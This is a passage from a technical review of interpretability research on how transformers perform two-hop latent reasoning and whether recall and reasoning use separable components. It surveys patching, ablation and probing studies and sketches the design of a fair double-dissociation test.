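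Wang, Yue and colleagues then looked for the algorithm by noising. They corrupted one input token at a time and counted how often patching a single activation changed the model's top answer. They also converted activations into word scores. After grokking, the model worked in two stages:

- Layers 1 to 5 retrieve the bridge entity (Michelle) at the position of the first relation ("wife"). At the position of the second relation ("born"), they only keep the relation for later.
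- Layers 6 to 8 bring the two together at the last position and retrieve the answer.

The bridge was readable after layer 5 as soon as the model had fitted its training data, long before it could answer new questions. Replacing the activation there had very little effect on the answer at that stage, but the effect grew as the model learned to generalize. A probe alone would have detected the bridge while the model was still answering mostly from memory.

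Why does the second stage appear so late? The researchers compare how many facts each solution has to store. Let $A$ be the number of single facts and $\phi$ the number of two-step training examples per single fact:

$$N_{\text{memorize}} = (1+\phi)A \qquad\qquad N_{\text{two-step}} \le 2A$$

The two-step algorithm stores every fact in the lower layers and stores the facts used as second steps again in the upper layers. With $\phi = 9$, memorizing requires storing 10 facts for every 2 that the algorithm needs. The model memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, but training also penalizes large weights, which favors the solution that stores fewer facts in the long run. Consistent with this explanation, a stronger penalty and a higher ratio $\phi$ both sped up grokking. At $\phi = 18$, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data.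 Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up grokking.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* uses a different method, measuring how much information models can store, and supports the idea that models learn a second copy of each fact. It also reports that very small models can get stuck memorizing the answers to two-step questions, even when they would perform better by combining facts.

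The second copy also explains why the model failed on the other 5%. Training doesn't reward the model for storing a fact in the upper layers if the fact is never used as a second step. The model still found the bridge in these questions, but the upper layers had no fact to retrieve. When the researchers made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that both halves stored the same facts, the model learned to answer these questions too, though much more slowly.

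In a second task, the same kind of model had to compare two entities, for example by age, which also requires two facts. The layout was different here. The model retrieved both facts in layers 1 to 5, each at its entity's position, and compared them in the upper layers. Neither lookup depends on the other, so one copy of each fact is enough, and the model succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison.

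### The two-hop curse

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported a similar failure in much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included both the single facts and the two-step answer for 450 cases, but only the single facts for another 243.

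The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing it out, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, loss was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

One possible reason is that the model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, the problem that back-patching was meant to solve in pretrained models. But if the facts were scattered at random across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. To test the idea directly, the researchers trained the first facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. This training also made the model worse at recalling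 single facts, so the test is inconclusive, but it provides no evidence that order was the main obstacle.

The later version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, keeps these results but no longer calls them a "curse". It reports that models can combine an invented fact with one they learned in pretraining. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then had to say who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so its score was nearly a third of the maximum possible.

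Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to link them directly.

The revised conclusion is that models can reason in two steps without writing out the intermediate step, but their success depends heavily on how they learned the facts. Some recent models do much better than older ones on real facts. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

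Balesni and colleagues leave open why one real fact makes such a difference, but the grokking experiments suggest an answer. Unlike an invented fact that the model has seen only by itself, a real fact about Scala has probably served as a second step in reasoning somewhere in the pretraining data, so the upper layers may already hold a usable copy.

They hypothesize that the failure comes from how the model handles Hay, the bridge between the two facts. The model learns to produce Hay as an output in "Russ is married to Hay", but receives it as an input in "Hay was born in Showing". Nothing forces the two representations to match, so the result of the first lookup may be useless as the starting point for the second.

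### The identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested whether the two representations match. Their questions start from a subject $a$, pass through a bridge $b$ and end at an answer $c$. The models were trained only on single steps, so every two-step question was new to them.

The researchers gave a GPT-2-style model the first half of a question, $a$ and its relation, and saved the activations at the relation, where the model predicts $b$. They then inserted these activations in place of $b$ in a question whose answer is $c$. If the model treated its prediction of $b$ like the token $b$, it would answer correctly. For the unseen combinations, it failed completely, so the prediction of $b$ from the first step did not work as input to the second.

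The remedy was to add training examples in which the input and the correct output are both $b$. These examples link $b$ as an input to $b$ as an output. With them, models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly 100% of the unseen questions when each subject had one possible answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-step relations, and therefore the number of possible answers per subject, rose to nine.

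It is tempting to conclude that the model can now take the second step. Lin and colleagues argue that it has mostly found a shortcut. Their evidence starts with a much simpler model, in which each input token adds its own fixed score to every possible output. The score for $c$ is then

$$\text{score}(c) = W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two relations. This model can't retrieve $b$ and then look something up, because it only adds three numbers. Yet with one first-step relation, it also succeeds once the identity examples are in the data.

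The identity examples help because they give the row of scores for $b$ a peak at $b$, in addition to the peak at $c$ from the second-step fact. The row for $a$ needs a peak at $b$. Training favors score tables that reuse the same pattern in many rows, so the row for $a$ gains a peak at $c$ as well. The second relation raises the scores of all possible answers, and $c$ ends up with the highest score. Without the identity examples, the row for $b$ needs a peak only at $c$ and the row for $a$ only at $b$, so the two rows have no pattern to share. For this simple case, Lin and colleagues prove under a technical assumption that the model gets every unseen question right with the identity examples (if there are enough items) and wrong without them.

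The shortcut also accounts for the falling accuracy. If a subject has nine possible answers, direct links from the subject point to all nine, and adding up scores is a poor way to choose the one that fits the first relation. An ordinary GPT-2-style model lost accuracy along with the simple model, and its scores formed a similar pattern. In another test, the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, and accuracy closely tracked the share that remained. The repair therefore seems to work item by item, without the model learning a general rule that an item is the same thing as input and output.

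Starting with smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights more strongly, made GPT-2 more accurate on the harder versions. It also brought the activations for $a$ and its relation closer to those for $b$, as a real two-step solution would require. The evidence for this comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the activations, so it is suggestive at best.

The researchers also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models after fine-tuning. They left out the first relation, for example by asking for the birthplace of a novel instead of the birthplace of its author. When a model could answer the full question, the shortened prompt also tended to raise the probability of the right city. This is consistent with a direct link from the novel to the city, but a model could also get the same result by filling in the missing author and taking both steps.

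### Latent steps in an arithmetic chain

Models can also get extra room for intermediate results without writing them as words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a model with three layers and two heads per layer that produces six vectors, called latent steps, before it answers. During training, the same network also learns to write out every intermediate value, and the version with latent steps learns to match the written-out version's internal state just before the answer.

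The task is a chain of sums. The first value $s_1$ is the first input $x_1$, and each later value is

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is $s_2 = 55$, which leaves 5, and the answer is $s_3 = 5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$.

Liang and Pan changed one input to make the model fail, then restored activations from the clean run. The results for the second and third inputs were very different:

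- After a change to $x_2$, restoring the activation at the marker just before the latent steps recovered up to 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring it at the first latent step recovered about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at later ones nothing.
- After a change to $x_3$, restoring any of the latent steps recovered nothing. Restoring the answer position after layer 2 recovered 100%.

The model therefore uses its latent steps to compute $s_2$, while $x_3$ goes directly to the answer position, where the model combines the two. The 100% at the answer position is weak evidence by itself, since only one layer remains after that patch. The 0% at the latent steps is stronger evidence, and probing results support it, since probes could read $x_3$ at the answer position but mostly not at the latent steps.

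The researchers also swapped the intermediate value $s_2$ by copying an activation between two prompts with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$. Copying the activation at the marker before the latent steps changed the answer to that of the other prompt in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first latent step and had fallen to 0.5% by the fifth.

The later latent steps also hold usable copies of $s_2$. When the answer position could draw on only one of the latent steps and the markers around them, accuracy was 94% with the third step and 80% with the fourth. Restoring these later steps after a change to $x_2$ probably fails because of a familiar problem with patching one of several copies: the answer position also reads the first two steps, which still hold the wrong value.

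On this short chain, the model does carry out an intermediate step, but it performs only the first of the two calculations in its latent steps. With three calculations, most versions of the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, probes and word scores usually revealed only the last one or two intermediate values, even when the chain had 31 calculations and the model had as many as 20 latent steps.

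This can still give correct answers because some calculations discard information about earlier inputs. For example, if the model keeps only the remainder after division by 50, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so it no longer matters which value came before. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication merges two values, and every earlier input continues to affect the result. The table shows the accuracy of three small models on chains of up to 32 inputs, alongside the share of possible multipliers that merge no values.

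| Divisor | Multipliers that merge nothing | Latent steps | No extra steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34% | 91% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 | 41% | 44% | 26% | 100% |
| 46 | 49% | 17% | 6% | 94% |
| 49 | 88% | 20% | 9% | 100% |
| 41 | 100% | 9% | 5% | 100% |

The latent steps help most when the task lets the model discard information. Writing out each value gave at least 90% accuracy for every divisor from 41 to 50 except 43, where it gave 29%. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables and varied how many of the tables merged values, so the effect isn't limited to prime numbers.

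### Steps in layers and steps in positions

These models have learned quite different arrangements, even though several of them use nearly the same architecture.

| Task | Source of the facts | Where the steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| Paths in trees | Prompt | Successive layers at the last position, with parallel searches elsewhere for long paths |
| Two-step facts, after grokking | Weights | Layers 1 to 5 at one position, then layers 6 to 8 at the next |
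| Comparing two entities | Weights | Two lookups in the same layers at different positions, then the comparison |
| Two-step facts with identity examples | Weights | Probably a direct link, with no second step |
| Arithmetic with latent steps | Prompt | Early latent positions, with the last calculation at the answer position |

When a model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps, each step that depends on the previous one requires more layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of steps, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

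A model that writes out its intermediate results can reuse the same layers at the next position. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyzes a one-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. The model adds each result to its input before taking the next step, so the path can have more steps than the model has layers. The same layer performs every step, so the steps cannot be assigned to different layers.

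The architecture sets these limits, but what a model does within them depends largely on its training data. The grokking model stored facts in one set of layers when its task was to compare them, and in two when its task was to chain them. It could use a fact as the second step of a chain only if its training had included examples that used that fact as a second step. In the arithmetic model, the late intermediate values disappeared when Liang and Pan removed all training on written steps.

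The length of training matters too. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a three-layer model prompts that contained both the necessary facts and distracting ones. The model guessed at random among the candidate answers for a long time during training, and then its accuracy abruptly rose to 100%. Researchers would need to patch the model after that rise to see how it reasons, because patching it earlier would show how it guesses.

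## Comparing recall and reasoning inside one model

Researchers have to test factual recall and reasoning in the same model to show that it uses different components for each. The strongest design for this is the double dissociation, which comes from studies of patients with brain injuries. Researchers disable one set of components and find that recall gets worse but reasoning doesn't, then disable another set and find the reverse. The table gives an invented example.

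| Components disabled | Recall accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 60% | 88% |
| Set B | 88% | 60% |

The result for set B, where the model loses its reasoning but keeps its recall, shows that recall is not simply more fragile than reasoning. Without it, the result for set A would be weak evidence, because any damage might have impaired recall first.

Two-step questions complicate the comparison because they can require recall as well as reasoning. To work out the capital of the state containing Dallas from memory, a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so disabling the components it needs for recall should damage its reasoning too. If its reasoning survives, the facts may have been in the questions, or the model may recall facts differently when it has to combine them.

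### A claimed double dissociation

In October 2025, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model with about 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, claimed to find a double dissociation. According to the abstract, disabling "recall circuits" lowered accuracy on facts by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling "reasoning circuits" lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by a comparable amount.

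The rest of the paper weakens this claim. According to the conclusion, the causal tests of attention heads were inconclusive, and the paper lists systematic patching and ablation as future work. The main evidence is therefore correlational, consisting of differences in the model's activity between recall prompts and reasoning prompts. The abstract mentions two model families, Qwen and Llama, but according to the limitations section, all experiments used the one Qwen model.

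Fifteen layers consistently favored recall (3 to 6, 8 to 15, 17, 19 and 25), and three favored reasoning (1, 2 and 18). Two of the three reasoning layers came before all the recall layers, so the model does not simply recall in early layers and reason in late ones. The layer results also fit poorly with those for attention heads. Some of the strongest reasoning heads were in layers 21, 26 and 27, none of which favored reasoning as a whole, and one of the strongest recall heads was in layer 2, which favored reasoning. Of the 784 heads, 239 favored recall, 219 favored reasoning and 125 were mixed. About 31% of the MLP neurons also distinguished between the two kinds of prompt.

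Differences this widespread may come from the prompts themselves. The study classified heads by five measures, such as entropy, that describe how widely a head spreads its attention. If a head divides its attention equally among $n$ tokens, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{n} = \log n$$

Doubling the prompt length raises this by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, even if the head does the same job. Among the specialized heads, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt was 6.83 standard deviations, so the two sets of values hardly overlapped. This separation would be unsurprising if all the reasoning prompts were longer than the recall prompts or had a different sentence structure. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the prompts, but any such difference in length or structure would be present in every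 subset.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar measures in the same Qwen model on 24 benchmarks and explicitly made no causal claims. In a separate probing experiment, their knowledge and reasoning tasks had different prompt templates, so they ran every task with both templates to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording.

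### Removing whole layers

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time from versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting its weights to zero. Removing the most important layers, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, lowered accuracy on math problems by 60% to 80%. These layers were the same across four versions of each model with different further training. On trivia questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%.

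If math stands for reasoning and trivia for recall, reasoning looks local and recall looks distributed in these results, which is the opposite of what the epilepsy study claimed in 2025. The results also fit poorly with the claimed double dissociation. Layer 23 appears on neither of that study's lists. Layer 1 is on its reasoning list, but Qwen could no longer write coherent text when Nepal and colleagues removed this layer, which makes it a poor candidate for a reasoning layer.

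The contrast between math and trivia may partly reflect the length of the answers. The Qwen models had to reason step by step on the math problems but answer the trivia questions concisely. Suppose removing a layer makes the model get 20% of its steps wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Accuracy then falls by 20% on a one-step question, but on a five-step problem it falls by

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

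Both numbers lie within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues found, although the layer would do equal damage to each step.

The scoring method can also change which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and concluded that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they found a similar contrast within the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU when they changed the scoring method. When they scored the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the model had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

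They scored their main test of commonsense knowledge by probabilities, while their main test of reasoning, a set of grade-school math problems, required written answers. The two tests therefore differed in both the kind of task and the scoring method. On another math test, which they scored by probabilities, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points, and the drops came from removing early and middle layers.

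### Removing rarely used directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide better evidence that recall can fail separately. In three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, another larger model, they kept only the weight directions with high estimated curvature. Curvature measures how sharply the model's loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, it is higher for directions that more inputs use.

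| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Math with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Comparing the second and third rows is most useful because the tasks are so similar. Some of the questions in both rows came from the same trivia benchmark, with the relevant Wikipedia page provided in only one of them. The edit damaged the model's ability to recall an answer but mostly preserved its ability to find one in a text. The researchers also chose the layers for their effect on memorized passages, not to separate recall from reasoning.

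This is only half of a double dissociation, because no second edit damaged reasoning and spared recall. The edit also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy on some of the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy on the relation between a company and its CEO fell by 78%. The removed directions may therefore matter for less common facts rather than for recall in general. Merullo and colleagues also edited a 1-billion-parameter model, but tested it only on memorized passages.

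A drop in a math score does not show that a model has lost its ability to reason, because the score combines planning with arithmetic. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the same solution to a word problem as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. When Nepal and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen, it correctly set up the division of 120 by 0.4 but got 2,400 instead of 300.

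### The same facts in one step and two

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides the closest comparison in a small model. Its 8-layer GPT-2-style model, trained from scratch on made-up tokens, learned single facts and two-step questions built from them. The single-fact and two-step questions therefore share their vocabulary and much of their format.

The researchers first tested whether the model uses the bridge vector it forms by layer 5. They replaced this vector with one for the same bridge entity, taken from a different single fact. Early in training, the model usually failed to give the right answer after this swap. Later, it answered correctly more often after the swap, and its accuracy on new two-step questions rose at the same time. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model depended on it.

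They then examined what the upper layers add. For single facts, a linear function predicted the final activation almost perfectly from the activation after layer 5. The answer was already present at that layer, and the upper layers mainly converted it into an output. For two-step questions, the linear fit at layer 5 was clearly worse, as expected if the model still had to bring in the bridge from another position and find the second fact.

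Blocking attention gave results that resemble a double dissociation. Blocking it in the lower layers harmed recall of single facts but hardly affected two-step questions, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected single facts. However, the researchers blocked different links between tokens in the two tasks.

In this model, too, the upper layers' role is hard to separate from recall, because the second step is itself a lookup. Like the grokking model, this one had failed on two-step questions when it had seen the second fact only in isolation. The researchers trained the upper layers further on such facts, presenting them as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on these questions improved substantially, although the extra training included no two-step questions. The apparent reasoning stage may therefore be largely recall from a different kind of input.

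### Prompts for a fair test

A fair test would use the same facts in several forms. These invented prompts show how the first three could look:

| Form | Clean prompt | Changed word | Clean and corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | "The state that contains the city of Dallas is" | Chicago | Texas, Illinois |
| Second fact | "The capital of the state called Texas is" | Illinois | Austin, Springfield |
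| Both facts | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | Chicago | Austin, Springfield |

The last two prompts have the same number of words and the same pair of answers, so a difference between their results is unlikely to come from length or from how the model produces the word "Austin". Researchers would still have to check that the token counts match.

A fourth type of prompt would state invented facts about which states two cities are in and what those states' capitals are, then ask for the capital of the state containing one of the cities. The model would have to combine these facts without recalling them from its weights. The other prompts would need unrelated sentences at the start to match this one's length.

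However, the task is much easier when the prompt contains the facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, without letting them write out their reasoning. With the facts in the prompt, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. From memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions, although they knew every fact. Researchers should therefore compare only sets in which the model answers all four forms correctly, with similar logit differences. Few sets may meet these conditions in a small pretrained model, so a model trained from scratch is the more realistic choice.

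### Interventions and controls

For every form, researchers would patch the attention and MLP outputs of each layer at each position, in both directions, whereas the epilepsy study patched its two kinds of question at different modules. Researchers would then use half of the facts to choose the most important components for each form, and the other half to test the effect of disabling those components.

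Layers may be too coarse a unit for comparing recall and reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from a closely matched prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The neurons for the different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so patching only whole layers could have missed the separation.

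This is the best model for a fair test, although none of the four domains was factual recall. The researchers also analyzed GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. This result is another reason to require that a small model can do the task.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar and other formal tasks shared few components with circuits for tasks such as reasoning, but they also shared few with one another. Yet when the researchers kept only one task's circuit and tested it on another task, the formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on non-formal ones. Two circuits can thus perform similar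 functions with little overlap, so overlap alone is not enough to measure separation. The researchers also warn against setting activations to zero, which can put the model into unnatural states.

Random controls need as much care as the main test. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports tests on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that combines ordinary attention with a faster alternative. Removing the 18 of its 24 layers that use the alternative lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 0.476 to 0.202, and removing 18 layers at random lowered it to 0.199. Because the two drops were nearly equal, the first is almost no evidence about the chosen layers in particular.

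Removing the six layers with ordinary attention raised perplexity (lower is better) to 625, compared with an average of 41,154 across five trials that each removed six random layers. But one of those trials removed layer 0 and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. The chosen layers look much less important than random ones if that trial is counted, and somewhat more important if it is excluded. Researchers should therefore compare the chosen layers with many random sets that match them in depth as well as size.

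Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several sets of random starting weights and more than one architecture, because a separation between recall and reasoning might appear in different places in different training runs, as the adjective head in Pythia-14M did.

### Which results would count

The table lists the predictions of three hypotheses. The "recall set" contains the components that matter most for single facts, and the "reasoning set" contains those that matter more for two-step questions than for either fact alone.

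| Hypothesis | Recall set disabled | Reasoning set disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms for recalling and combining facts | Questions from memory fail, but two-step questions with supplied facts survive | Both kinds of two-step question fail, but single facts survive |
| A second copy of the facts in later layers | Questions from memory fail, but two-step questions with supplied facts survive | Two-step questions from memory fail, but the other forms survive |
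| One shared mechanism | All forms fail | No such set exists, or disabling it also harms single facts |

Only the first row is a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. The fourth form of the prompt distinguishes it from the second row. Without that form, a second store of facts would look like a reasoning mechanism. Disabling parts of the reasoning set separately provides a further check. If each part affects only questions that end in particular facts, the set probably stores those facts. If the same part affects two-step questions regardless of the facts, the set is more likely to combine them.

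Whether recall is local and reasoning distributed is a separate question, since two mechanisms can be distinct and equally concentrated. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the smallest sets of components that are sufficient for the first and second fact, and $S_{12}$ the smallest set that is sufficient for the two-step question. The number of additional components that reasoning requires is

$$E = |S_{12}| - |S_1 \cup S_2|$$

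If facts stand in for definitions, the 2025 claim predicts that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are small and $E$ is large. A small $E$ would mean that two-step reasoning needs little beyond the two lookups. If $E$ is about as large as $S_2$, a second copy of the second fact could account for it, so only an $E$ much larger than $S_2$ would support distributed reasoning. Large $S_1$ and $S_2$ with a small $E$ would count against the claim.
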